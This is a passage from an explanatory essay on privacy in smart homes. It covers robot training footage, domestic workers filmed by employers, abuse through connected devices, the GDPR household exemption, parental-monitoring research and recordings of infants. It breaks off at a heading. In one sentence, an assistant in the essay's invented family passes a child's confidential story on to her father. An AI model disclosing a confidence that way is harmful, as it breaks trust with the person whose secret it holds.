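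iRobot had done several things that critics of Meta ask for. The robots were development models that it never sold to the public, and they carried a green sticker warning that they were recording video. The people who took them home were employees or paid volunteers who had signed an agreement to send data to the company. But iRobot also left it to them to remove anything sensitive from the robot's surroundings, including children. A parent can hardly keep a child out of the hallway whenever the vacuum runs. Some testers later told Guo that they felt misled, because they had not understood that people would look at the pictures.

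Sama's ban on phones in the office was a sensible precaution against such leaks, since annotators working at home can copy whatever is on their screens. But it couldn't prevent strangers from seeing the pictures as part of their job, which was the original intrusion. The vacuum needed to tell a chair leg from a cable, and a picture of a woman on the toilet didn't help with that. If iRobot had discarded every picture containing a person before sending the rest to Scale AI, the workers would have had nothing so intimate to post. Software would have missed some pictures of people, but far fewer of them would have left the company.

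### Household robots

Makers of household robots now gather footage in similar ways, and they want more of it. A robot vacuum has to avoid objects, but a robot that loads a dishwasher has to learn how people handle them, which requires video of hands, movements and whole rooms.

The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a humanoid robot for the home. When Neo can't do a chore, a company employee can steer it remotely and see the room through its cameras. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told *The Wall Street Journal* that 1X needed data from customers' homes to improve the robot. According to the company, the owner must approve each remote session, can put rooms off limits and can have people blurred in the operator's view. These controls are better than a general clause in a privacy policy, but the blurring could fail, as Meta's did, and the owner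 makes these choices for everyone in the home.

Other companies collect the footage before they sell a robot. Figure, an American rival, announced in September 2025 that it would record everyday activity in homes belonging to Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 residential units. Sunday Robotics has sent people gloves that record how they do their chores. Paid volunteers at least know they are making training data, as iRobot's testers partly did, and a company can tell them when to start and stop. Recording has no such limit when a robot learns from its customers, because every chore it does badly gives the company a reason to keep the footage.

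## Domestic workers, partners and guests recorded in someone else's home

The owner of a household robot or camera makes its privacy choices for everyone in the home, including any nanny, cleaner or carer. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK about cameras and speakers that interpret what they record. The title comes from a nanny who compared her employer's cameras to the all-seeing villain of *The Lord of the Rings*.

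### How the study worked

The participants included nannies, carers, cleaners and a gardener. Ten were migrants, and seven lived in their employers' homes. He and colleagues recruited them through Facebook groups and university mailing lists, and accepted only people who regularly dealt with AI-driven devices at work and in their own homes. The video interviews lasted 74 minutes on average. Because participants' understanding of "AI" varied, the interviewers asked about specific functions, such as whether a camera could detect crying.

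The researchers analysed the answers using communication privacy management, a theory of how people handle private information in their relationships. The communication scholar Sandra Petronio first set it out in 1991. In this theory, ownership means having a rightful claim to a piece of information, and control means the rules that owners set for passing it on. Turbulence occurs when somebody breaks those rules and the people involved have to renegotiate them.

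In the invented family, Nell owned her story about reading aloud. She made her mother, Ruth, a co-owner by telling her the story, on the condition that Ruth tell nobody. The assistant's summary to Owen broke that rule and created turbulence for Ruth, who has to explain to Nell a disclosure she didn't make. Under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, the test would be whether the flow of information fitted the norms of family life. Petronio's theory is about how particular people make and enforce their own rules, so it is well suited to a workplace where one side can make hardly any rules.

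### What the workers described

Some workers complained about where employers put cameras. One live-in nanny had worked with a camera in her bedroom. A carer had a job where a camera covered even the bathroom, and his employer acted only after he complained. The nanny also saw an employer slap a colleague who had been caught on camera using her phone. When the same employer demanded the nanny's phone, she handed it over at once.

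Workers also complained about what the devices inferred, fearing that employers would treat alerts for movement or crying as a measure of performance. A log might show that a baby began crying at 14:10 and an adult came in at 14:16. The nanny may have been in the bathroom, or the parents may have told her to let the baby settle. The log doesn't record the reason, and she may never see the log. He and colleagues report this as a fear and describe no employer who punished a worker over such a log; the slap followed ordinary live footage.

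Another live-in nanny found a previous worker's name still stored on the household's speaker. She asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" Other participants had come across old voice histories. Keeping the earlier worker's name clearly fails storage limitation, because any reason the household had to recognise her voice ended with her job.

A few participants said that employers asked them to review what children, mostly aged six to 12, had said to an AI assistant. This makes a nanny responsible for spotting problems without clear instructions on what counts as a problem, and she may get the blame if she misses something. The task also gives another adult access to things a child may have said in confidence. The nanny who found the stored name felt it invaded her privacy and the child's.

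The researchers treat employment agencies as a threat in their own right. Participants said that contracts used vague terms such as "CCTV" or "security systems", which could cover a camera that analyses sound and behaviour. One carer's agency told him that privacy training was not part of its service. Some migrant workers felt unable to refuse a heavily monitored home because they feared losing their visa or being blacklisted. These accounts are good evidence that contracts were unclear, but weaker evidence of how agencies generally behave, because only seven of the 18 participants are listed as working through one and the researchers did not interview any agencies.

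Many participants also saw advantages in cameras. Footage could show that they had done their work well or settle a dispute with a child about what had happened. One housekeeper, who worked for a government official with more than 20 cameras and a team of bodyguards, felt "100% secure".

### How far the evidence goes

Eighteen interviews can show that a problem exists, such as the stored names of former workers, but not how common it is. The study selected people who already worked around smart devices, and it relied on their accounts without inspecting the devices or interviewing employers. Much of what it reports about AI comes from one live-in nanny, who described the stored name, the review of a child's questions, and a camera that turned to face her while she held a crying baby.

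Two American studies draw on 2019 interviews with 25 childcare workers, 22 of whom had worked in a home with an indoor camera. *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2022) found that the workers' attitudes to cameras often depended on how employers used the footage. *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids* (Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues, 2025) compared these interviews with 16 interviews of parents who employed nannies or au pairs.

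The parents' answers help to explain why workers so rarely object. Most parents thought they should tell a nanny about indoor cameras, but fewer had done so. One parent installed a second camera without mentioning it, because the nanny had not complained about the first. Some nannies were reluctant to ask about cameras in case the question looked suspicious, so the silence that the parents took as consent may have been caution.

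Most of the American nannies were comfortable with smart speakers because an employer could not easily use one to monitor a nanny, but participants in Britain worried about the speakers' stored voice histories and memory functions. Newer assistants remember more, which may explain the difference, but the studies covered different jobs in different countries, so they can't establish a trend. None of the American nannies knew of a camera in a bathroom or in a nanny's bedroom, perhaps because only the au pairs among them lived with their employers.

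One American nanny lost a job over footage that her employers said showed her using her phone for about ten minutes while the child played on the floor. She believed they were discriminating against her because of her religion and using the footage as an excuse. With a camera that writes descriptions, an employer could find such footage by searching for "phone".

### Partners and guests

The person who installs a device tends to control it within families too. One of the British workers lived with her father, who had bought the family's cameras, and only he could manage, delete or share the recordings. She had little more control over recording at home than she did as a bystander at work.

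Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, use the term "intimate threats" for privacy violations by partners, relatives, friends and carers, including cases in which nobody means any harm. For example, a travelling parent might open the baby monitor to check that the other parent has put the baby to bed. They also mention a case in which an internet-connected scale sent the weight of someone's secret lover to the deceived partner's phone.

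Ordinary security does little to stop someone who knows the answers to your security questions and can pick up your phone. Designers have often overlooked this problem. A review that Levy and Schneier cite examined 40 academic analyses of smart home security. Together, the analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers.

Consent doesn't solve the problem either. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* points out that the person doing the watching often has the authority to consent for the person being watched. The law gives parents this authority, for example, and a household camera's design can create it by letting one person accept the terms on behalf of another.

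Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) studied how people use control of connected home devices to abuse their partners in *It’s the Equivalent of Feeling Like You’re in Jail*. They interviewed three survivors and 17 people who support survivors, mostly in the American Midwest, and collected 39 instances of such abuse. Some abusers hid cameras, while others used cameras the couple had bought together to watch a child or a pet. Several kept their access after moving out. Abusers also changed the heating and flickered the lights remotely.

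Five participants described abusers who tracked a partner's movements through logs from alarms, garage doors or lights. A garage door log records only a time and whether the door opened, but that is enough for a controlling husband to know when his wife left the house. Data minimisation limits what a device collects, but even minimal data can be dangerous if the person who sees it knows the other person's routine.

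Survivors may need more records, but of a different kind. One survivor's partner had denied having access to their video doorbell, but his phone was on its list of authorised devices. The doorbell also logged live viewing, but he could have deleted the entries. Stephenson and colleagues found that devices rarely showed who had used them, which made abuse hard to prove. A log that no user could erase, listing each account that opened the camera, would hold a few lines a day and serve a clear purpose. Acting on it could still be dangerous, since an abuser who loses access may retaliate.

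Most of the study's accounts are second-hand, but it does establish that abusers use ordinary household products, with no hacking required.

Guests have the least information about the recording, but they are usually the most free to leave. Piotr, the neighbour, could stop visiting the kitchen if he knew about the camera. He is unlikely to learn much from the manufacturer. According to *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), privacy policies rarely explain what happens to the data of people who don't use the product. He could ask Owen to turn the camera off, but earlier research reviewed by Abu-Salma and colleagues found that visitors are more conscious than owners of how awkward it is to ask.

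### The household exemption

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts data processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The UK kept this exemption after leaving the EU. According to the GDPR's preamble, the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial activity, and the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, such as camera makers.

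The leading case is *Ryneš*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2014 under the GDPR's predecessor. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after several attacks on his family and home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. After somebody broke a window, he gave the police a recording that helped to identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The court ruled that using a security camera that covers even part of a public space is not a purely household activity, so the household exemption did not apply and Ryneš had to follow data protection law. This did not in itself make the camera illegal, because the court also said that a homeowner can have a legitimate interest in protecting his property and family.

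The English County Court considered similar facts in *Fairhurst v Woodard*, a dispute between neighbours about a Ring video doorbell and security cameras. One camera, on Jon Woodard's garden shed, pointed towards a car park that Mary Fairhurst used. According to the Law Gazette, the judge found that one of the cameras had a very wide field of view and recorded her driving in and out. Woodard claimed crime prevention as his legitimate interest, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. On 12 October 2021 Fairhurst won on harassment and data protection, as Preston (2021) explains in *Fairhurst v Woodard, Neighbour CCTV harassment and data protection claim succeeds*, but she lost on nuisance.

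The judge applied something close to a minimisation test to sound. She found that the devices picked up speech from too far away, according to Herrington Carmichael's *Ring Doorbell and video cameras breach neighbour’s data protection rights*. The Gazette, a local newspaper, gives the range as 40 feet. A camera can show who is trying a car door without recording a conversation 40 feet away. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how a judge can accept an owner's purpose and still reject part of the data collection.

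In both cases the cameras faced outwards. If a camera sees only the inside of a house or its garden, data protection law "will not apply to you", according to ICO guidance quoted in the Law Gazette. The law can still apply to what the owner does with the recording. The EU court held in an earlier case, *Lindqvist* (2003), that publishing personal information on a website open to anyone was not a household activity. Ara's *Hidden camera for 'nannies', the new parental neurosis* describes parents who post clips of their nannies on Instagram. Those parents probably can't rely on the exemption for the posting, even if it covers the filming.

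### A nanny in Ruth and Owen's kitchen

Suppose Ruth and Owen live in England and hire Teresa to look after Nell between school and dinner. Their kitchen camera films Teresa, and its maker stores the clips and written descriptions of them for 30 days. Teresa's rights depend on whether the household exemption covers the couple, which neither *Ryneš* nor *Fairhurst* settles.

Ruth and Owen could say that they are parents watching their own child at home, not running a business. Teresa could reply that the kitchen is her workplace, and that managing an employee is not "purely" personal. Her argument is stronger if they use the recordings to judge her work, for example by counting her breaks, than if they only look in to see whether Nell has arrived, which is close to ordinary family life. He et al. write as if UK data protection law binds household employers, but they do not discuss the exemption.

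| | If the exemption applies to the parents | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The maker, for purposes it decides | The maker and the parents, each for what they decide |
| Minimisation by the parents | No duty under data protection law | Film only where and when Nell needs it, without sound, and delete within days |
| Minimisation by the maker | Keep and analyse only what its own stated purposes need | The same |
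| What Teresa can ask of the parents | Whatever her contract and other laws give her | An explanation, a copy, deletion, and an end to filming she objects to |
| What Teresa can ask of the maker | A copy and deletion of data it controls | The same |

These rights to deletion and to object have exceptions, for example where somebody needs a recording for a legal claim.

The maker might argue that it only stores clips on the family's instructions, which would make it a processor (a company that handles data for somebody else) rather than a controller. A processor must keep data secure, but the duty to minimise it falls on the controller. If the maker won this argument and the exemption covered the parents, nobody would have a duty to Teresa to minimise the stored clips. The argument is weak where the maker sets the retention period, designs the descriptions or uses clips to improve its software,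 because it is then deciding how or why to process them.

Teresa would also have practical trouble. She has no account, so the maker may not know which clips show her. She could send a photograph and her working hours, but that would give the maker more data about her. The clips also show Nell, so the maker has to consider Nell's privacy before releasing a copy. It might well tell Teresa to ask Ruth and Owen.

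Teresa would do better to negotiate before she starts work. The British workers suggested useful terms, including a break area that no device monitors and a promise to erase recordings when the job ends. She could also ask the parents to turn off sound and written descriptions while she is there. Ruth and Owen could still see that Nell was safe. But a worker who needs the job badly may not feel able to ask.

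### For and against the exemption

Without the exemption, Owen would need a legal basis to keep an address book or film Nell's birthday party, and each guest could demand a copy of the video. To enforce such rules, officials would have to investigate what families do at home, which would itself seriously invade their privacy. The exemption can also protect the weaker person. If Ruth secretly recorded a violent husband, it could stop him from using data protection law to demand the recordings, though another exception might also protect her.

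A bystander therefore loses these rights against the person with the most power over her. Levy and Schneier argue that judges and legislators tend to protect families from the state more than they protect privacy within the family. Other laws still forbid harassment and secretly filming people undressing, but they don't give Teresa a general right to know how long her employers keep a recording of her lunch break.

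Research in Jordan suggests how employers may interpret a data protection law that does not clearly define how it applies inside homes. Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with people from the first round. Jordan passed such a law between the two rounds. Employers who had justified cameras on safety grounds now also cited the law, and one said, "The law does not say we cannot use cameras." Workers objected less than they had in 2022 and were more likely to adapt.

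The second round included only seven employers, and homes had more devices by then, so the law may not have caused the change. Migrant domestic workers in Jordan also can't change employers without written approval, which gives them less bargaining power than Teresa. Still, an employer in England could easily make the same mistake of treating an exemption from data protection law as permission to film a worker however he likes.

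The law still applies to manufacturers, so it could protect workers by regulating the product rather than every parent. He and colleagues recommend that devices delete or de-identify a worker's data when the job ends, let people without administrator rights see the data held about them and request that it be deleted, and show on the device itself when AI analysis is running. Deletion at the end of a job would depend on the employer remembering to tell the device that the worker had left. A more reliable design would give each worker's profile an expiry date from the start and require the employer to renew it.

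## Parents monitoring children: what the studies found

Nell has no more control over the kitchen camera than Teresa, the nanny, does. Owen can read every description the software writes about his daughter. Most people would consider this part of looking after a child, but it doesn't necessarily make her safer or him better informed. Psychologists were studying the effects of parental monitoring long before homes had such cameras, and they found that parents learn most of what they know from what their children tell them.

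### Where parents' knowledge comes from

By the late 1990s, many studies had found that teenagers whose parents monitored them closely were less likely to break the law, and scholars advised parents to track their children more carefully. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that researchers had typically measured monitoring by asking how much parents knew about their children's activities. This measure is flawed because parents can know a lot without watching or asking, if their child talks to them.

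Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They measured parents' knowledge separately from its three possible sources: disclosure (what the child tells them), solicitation (their efforts to find out by asking) and control (rules that require the child to say where she is going and with whom). *The Role of Rigidity in Adaptive and Maladaptive Families* describes an Italian version of the questionnaire, in which teenagers answer nine questions about their parents' knowledge, five about disclosure, five about solicitation and six about control, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

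Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them, and this disclosure was also most closely linked to lower delinquency, including less contact with the police. This was true for boys and girls, for children with and without behaviour problems, and in both the children's and the parents' answers. According to *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent*, a summary of the Swedish research, parents' control was linked to good adjustment only after the researchers accounted statistically for children's feelings of being controlled, which were linked to poor adjustment.

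Tilton-Weaver and Marshall write in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that only one of the original questions about disclosure measured whether children were willing to tell their parents things. A teenager who answered only when pressed could therefore have scored high on disclosure. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues argued in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior* (2006) that it was premature to conclude that parents have little influence, because how parents treat their children may affect how much the children tell them.

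Stattin and Kerr also compared disclosure with questions and rules, not with cameras or location tracking. Owen could learn from a camera when Nell came home, but their results give reason to doubt that he would learn what was troubling her.

### Deterrence and rules

Monitoring might protect children even if parents learn nothing from it. Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge*, accept that most of what parents know comes from what their children tell them. They give the example of a teenager who knows that her parents can check her phone's location. She may avoid places where she would get into trouble, even if her parents never open the app.

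Aks and colleagues found three studies that tested how much of the link between monitoring and behaviour depends on parents' knowledge. The best designed, by Lippold and colleagues, followed 780 children from rural schools. It measured monitoring in the autumn of sixth grade, parents' knowledge the next spring and the children's behaviour two years after that. Each extra point of monitoring went with 0.29 points more knowledge, and each point of knowledge with 0.12 points less substance use. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 0.035 points through knowledge. A further reduction of 0.20 points was unrelated to knowledge, so knowledge accounted for only about 15% of the total reduction in substance use. For delinquency, it accounted for 34%.

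This is some of the best evidence that monitoring has benefits, but the other two studies add little support. Researchers ran 16 tests across the three studies, and only four showed a statistically significant link between monitoring and behaviour once knowledge was held fixed. In two of those four, more monitoring was associated with *more* substance use. The overall range that Aks and colleagues report, 6% to 34%, leaves out tests in which the two effects were in opposite directions.

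Monitoring can deter a child only if the child knows about it, so a hidden camera doesn't work as a deterrent. Keeping a long archive also adds little deterrence, because the teenager in the example stays out of trouble without her parents looking at anything.

Rules have somewhat better support than questioning. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* summarises research in which parents' rules helped prevent criminal behaviour, while questioning had no similar protective effect. But Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe another Swedish study in which rules predicted a fall in self-esteem as well as in rule-breaking. Teenagers who felt overcontrolled went on to break more rules and show more symptoms of depression.

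### Differences by age and risk

The averages do not show the large differences between children. The first, third and fourth findings below come from studies that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall review, and the second comes from the Swedish cohort.

| Young people | Finding |
|---|---|
| American early adolescents who had a lot of unsupervised time or doubted their parents' authority | Delinquency fell when mothers asked more questions |
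| Swedish teenagers with adventurous temperaments or poor relationships with their parents | Parents' questions could make outcomes worse |
| Younger Swedish adolescents | Rules about whereabouts went with choosing *more* delinquent friends |
| Older Swedish adolescents | The same kind of rules went with choosing less delinquent friends |

The American and Swedish findings on questioning are hard to reconcile, since teenagers who get on badly with their parents often also doubt their parents' authority. Unsupervised time may explain part of the difference, because a mother's questions can help when no adult is around in the afternoon. The findings on friends contradict the common assumption that rules matter most for younger adolescents, although parents may have set stricter rules because they already disliked their child's friends.

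Almost all of this research concerns adolescents. Nell is nine, younger than nearly every participant, and a parent can reasonably supervise her more closely than a fifteen-year-old. The studies don't show how much of that supervision should involve recording her.

### Snooping, secrecy and the problem of cause

Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013), in *I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged 13 on average at the start, and both their parents for three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy more, both mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later. The adolescents' increased secrecy explained this link for mothers but not for fathers.

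Hawk concluded in Nautilus' *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids* that highly intrusive behaviour "is ultimately going to backfire" on parents. But even if a child becomes more secretive after parents snoop, that doesn't prove the snooping was the cause. A boy might start hiding things because he has begun to drink, his parents might then search his room out of suspicion, and he might hide even more. Worried parents monitor more, so monitoring can accompany problem behaviour that it did not cause. Problem behaviour can also reduce what parents know. *A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (2011), which surveyed 2,941 adolescents every year from grades 9 to 12, found that problem behaviour and parental knowledge affected each other.

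Comparisons between families also do not necessarily show how a change within one family would affect a child. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* notes that teenagers in families with more rules may behave better than other teenagers, but that does not mean a particular teenager will behave better after her parents add a rule.

Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues separated the two comparisons in *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*. They surveyed 244 Dutch adolescents three times over six months. The questions included whether parents were "always nosing into my business" and whether the adolescent kept a lot of secrets about free time. Using the usual method, which mixes both comparisons, they found, as Hawk had, that privacy invasion predicted slightly more secrecy three months later, with a coefficient of 0.11 (zero would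 mean no relationship).

They then separated stable differences between families from changes within each family. Between families, the correlation was strong, at 0.65, so adolescents who generally felt spied on also generally kept more secrets. Within families, the direction reversed, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. When adolescents became more secretive than usual, they reported less privacy invasion three months later, with coefficients of −0.39 and −0.27. Privacy invasion no longer predicted later secrecy.

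Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that secrecy may help adolescents gain some privacy because their parents back off. The study was short, about a quarter of the participants were missing from each of the later surveys, and it measured parents' intrusiveness only through the adolescents' perceptions. It therefore weakens the claim that snooping makes a child more secretive but does not disprove it. Neither study supports the idea that parents who invade a child's privacy end up better informed.

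### What safety apps do

Parents can use software to monitor children without asking them anything. *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) analysed 75 Android apps that promised to keep teenagers safe online. The study identified 42 features, which appeared 382 times across the apps. Of these appearances, 89% supported control by parents and 11% helped teenagers manage their own behaviour. Features that encouraged parents and teenagers to talk about what happened online made up less than 1%.

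*Protection or punishment* (2021) repeated the exercise with 58 apps and found that monitoring and restriction features had generally become more common. Some apps also sent activity reports to the child, so she could at least see what her parents saw.

Evidence that such software protects children is mixed. Wisniewski and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which technical restrictions had no significant effect on children's exposure to explicit content or risky contacts. In a 2009 study, teenagers whose home computers had parental control software had 65% lower odds of seeing unwanted sexual material. This kind of filter can work without showing parents which pages their child tried to open. It is therefore better for data minimisation than a browsing log, provided it doesn't block pages the child needs, such as advice on abuse.

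For *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues went through 29,272 reviews on Google's app store and found 736 that children aged eight to 19 had apparently written about 37 safety apps. Children gave the apps an average of 1.79 stars out of five, compared with 3.66 in the remaining reviews, which came mostly from parents. Children gave one star in 76% of their reviews. Of the unfavourable reviews, 35% complained that an app was too restrictive and 23% that it invaded the child's privacy. Other children blamed their parents for using an app instead of talking to them.

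About a fifth of the children's reviews were favourable, so the objection isn't universal. Children who liked the apps often valued help with their own behaviour, such as controlling unhealthy habits. Others said that an app kept them safe, or liked being able to negotiate with their parents for more freedom. Angry people are more likely to write reviews, and one app received 216 of the 736, so the proportions don't show how children in general feel.

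Letting parents and teenagers monitor each other does not by itself make their relationship equal, because teenagers still can't set rules for their parents. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) describes Co-oPS, an app that lets parents and teenagers review each other's installed apps and privacy permissions. When researchers tested it with 19 parent-teenager pairs, the teenagers showed little interest in their parents' security and privacy.

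### Location tracking

Digital tracking of adolescents by their parents is now common, at least in the Netherlands. Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026), in *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, surveyed 525 pairs of parents and adolescents in October 2024. The adolescents were 14 on average. Of the parents, 96.4% checked school information such as grades online, 90.1% looked at the child's bank account, and 65.7% tracked the child's location. These figures include parents who looked only a few times a year. Parents who often tracked location were only slightly more likely to check grades often (correlation 0.20), so the different kinds of tracking don't seem to be a single habit.

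Most of the adolescents accepted the tracking, although they accepted location tracking less than the other kinds. Frequent tracking had no clear link with anxiety or other measures of their well-being, but it was associated with overprotective parenting and with seeing the world as dangerous. Older adolescents were more likely to have a parent who often tracked their location, probably because they go out alone more.

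These results are reassuring about one possible harm, but Boele and colleagues questioned everyone at a single point in time, so they can't tell whether frightened parents track more or whether tracking makes parents more frightened. They also did not test whether tracking prevents accidents or crime. They point out that digital tracking is precise but doesn't show feelings or motives. If Nell were at the extra reading lesson she wanted to keep secret, a location app would correctly show Owen an unfamiliar address, but not why she was there.

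The Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) uses "digital consent" to distinguish helpful oversight from controlling surveillance. Consent is a better test than the technology used, because two friends may be happy to share their locations with each other. But a child whose parents pay for her phone may not be free to refuse, so her parents would also have to let her switch the tracking off sometimes.

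### Smart homes and autistic children

The case for monitoring is stronger when a child faces a specific danger. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five mothers of autistic children aged eight to 11 in June and July 2026 for *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children*. They also analysed 76 posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu about families' experiences, 47 of them explicitly about autism. They used 245 posts from another network, Weibo, for comparison with families in general.

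The researchers use "monitored independence" to describe a child getting more physical distance from a parent who can still see or contact them. One boy insisted on going out alone and shouted at his mother when she followed him, but he had little awareness of traffic and sometimes wandered towards car parks. A watch that reported his approximate location gave him more freedom by letting his mother stay further back.

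Another mother went to a film after her daughter fell asleep. A device alerted her that the child had left the bedroom, and she spoke to her daughter by voice and video before driving home. The alert contained only that one fact, which was enough for the mother to know she should get in touch. It worked only because she was close enough to return.

Monitoring could fail simply because a child took off the watch. When the first boy's mother rang his watch several times, the vibration upset him, and he took it off and threw it onto the sofa, which also ended the location tracking. Four of the five mothers described problems with children wearing such watches.

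The children also had views on privacy, even when they couldn't explain them. One boy turned his back on a camera, covered it or demanded that his mother switch it off, which she sometimes did. Another family kept its cameras covered until it needed them, and a third kept cameras out of the bedroom and bathroom and required the watch only at school and on trips out. Each of these compromises is a form of data minimisation, because it limits recording to the times and places where the parent sees a danger.

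Xiang and colleagues did not interview any children or measure whether the devices reduced accidents. Five interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are, but they do show that a parent can badly need location data without needing a camera in every room.

### Transcripts, summaries or alerts

Data minimisation normally restricts companies, but we can also ask what a parent needs to know and for what purpose. Suppose Nell is now 14 and talks to a chatbot most evenings. Her parents could receive every transcript, a weekly summary, or an alert only when she seems to be in serious danger.

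A full transcript gives the most context, and a parent might spot a danger that software had missed. It also contains Nell's worries, her questions about her body and whatever her friends have told her in confidence. Parents of a young child have a better case for reading recent conversations, for example through an AI toy's review function. At 14, Nell could open another account, and her parents would then see a harmless transcript and believe they were well informed.

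A summary can be more intrusive than a full transcript because parents are more likely to read it. It may also be wrong. "Nell discussed self-harm" could describe her own intentions, a friend's or the plot of a novel, and her parents could find out only by asking her or opening the transcript. A list of broad topics would reveal less, but "health" or "friendships" would hardly help parents recognise an emergency.

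In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that could alert parents to a possible risk of self-harm but did not let them read their teenager's conversations. A parent and a teenager could link their accounts if both agreed. The parent could then set hours when the chatbot was unavailable, switch off features such as voice and memory, and stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations. If the company's software detected signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm, trained staff would review the case and could notify the parents, sharing only the information needed to protect the teenager. A teenager could unlink the accounts, but OpenAI would notify the parent.

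Of the three options, this design comes closest to data minimisation for parents who monitor to prevent serious harm. It lets a teenager complain about her father without sending him the complaint. But if ten of 10,000 teenagers are in serious danger in a given month, software that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 109 alerts, only nine of them correct. Staff can remove many of the false alarms, but then a stranger reads what the teenager wrote, even when nothing was wrong.

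Alerts limit what parents see, but the company still collects just as much because its software has to check every conversation. An alert can also contain too little information. "Your child may be in distress" is alarming and doesn't help a parent decide what to do, so the adequacy requirement may justify including a few relevant lines of the conversation. If a parent might be the source of the danger, the alert should go to someone else.

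After a real emergency, Nell's parents might need to read more of what she writes for a few weeks. They could agree with her on an end date, as they might on a curfew. Access to everything she had written since she was nine would be much harder to justify.

### The child's right to privacy

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989, gives children their own claim to privacy. Article 16 protects a child from "arbitrary or unlawful interference with his or her privacy, family, home or correspondence". The Convention also gives parents the main responsibility for bringing up their children. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' guidance as long as it is consistent with the child's "evolving capacities", meaning her growing ability to understand and decide things for herself.

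In 2021 the Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the Convention, applied these articles to digital technology in its General Comment 25. It stated that any interference with a child's privacy should serve a legitimate purpose, be proportionate, uphold data minimisation and respect the child's best interests. It added that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and in keeping with the child's evolving capacities. It also warned that careless monitoring could stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive.

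Neither document gives Nell an easy way to challenge Owen. The Convention binds governments, not individual parents, and the United States has never ratified it. The General Comment is an authoritative interpretation but isn't legally binding. A government could still use both to decide what companies may offer parents. For example, it could require monitoring software to notify the child when it is running.

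Parents can reasonably reply that a child can't always recognise a groomer or judge how dangerous her own thoughts have become, and that a parent who respected her privacy and missed the signs would have to live with the result. This argument is strong when there is a particular danger and monitoring is likely to reveal it, as with the boy who walked towards traffic. It is much weaker as a reason to read everything a child says, because the research gives little reason to expect routine surveillance to keep her safer or her parents better informed.

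## Recording infants: research archives and commercial baby monitors

Babies can't object to being recorded, so their parents decide for them. Researchers have recorded a few babies for hundreds or thousands of hours to learn how children begin to talk. Commercial baby monitors film far more babies in similar scenes, but under very different rules.

### The Human Speechome Project

In July 2005 Deb Roy, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Rupal Patel, of Northeastern University, began recording their newborn son at home, and they continued until he was three. Eleven cameras and 14 microphones in the ceilings covered the rooms where the family lived, including the bedrooms and the bathroom.

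*Predicting the birth of a spoken word* (Roy, Frank and colleagues, 2015) reports a total of about 90,000 hours of video and 120,000 hours of audio. Deb Roy had earlier put the audio at 140,000 hours. These totals exceed the roughly 26,000 hours in three years because many cameras and microphones recorded at once.

The project needed dense recordings because it aimed to trace how a child learns each word. Roy, Patel and colleagues write in *The Human Speechome Project* that most earlier researchers had relied on recordings of less than 1.5% of what a child hears and says. A researcher can't tell from so small a sample when a child first used a word or what the child had heard before then.

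The family had unusually good controls over recording. Touch screens beside the light switches turned the sound and video on or off, and motorised shutters covered any camera that wasn't recording. An "oops" button permanently deleted as many minutes as the user chose. The family used it 109 times in the first six months, deleting about eight minutes each time on average. They also paused the sound for about an hour a day, mostly around the adults' dinner, and the video for about two hours, mostly during nursing. The recordings went first to computers in the basement, and the team took them to MIT later, so the family could delete a moment before it left the house, whereas Amazon's customers could only ask the company to delete recordings it already had.

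An MIT ethics committee approved the project. Relatives, babysitters and close friends gave written consent to non-commercial research. Occasional visitors were told about the recording and agreed verbally. Otherwise, the family paused the system or the team deleted the footage. A neighbour like Piotr would therefore have known about the cameras. The babysitters' consent is less reassuring because their employers were asking for it.

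The researchers published statistics about individual words but not the recordings. Nearly 70 annotators heard some of the recordings, and each received 15-minute blocks in random order to protect the family's privacy, as Roy explains in *New Horizons in the Study of Child Language Acquisition*. The annotators transcribed only speech the boy could have heard while awake between the ages of nine and 24 months.

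#### What the recordings taught

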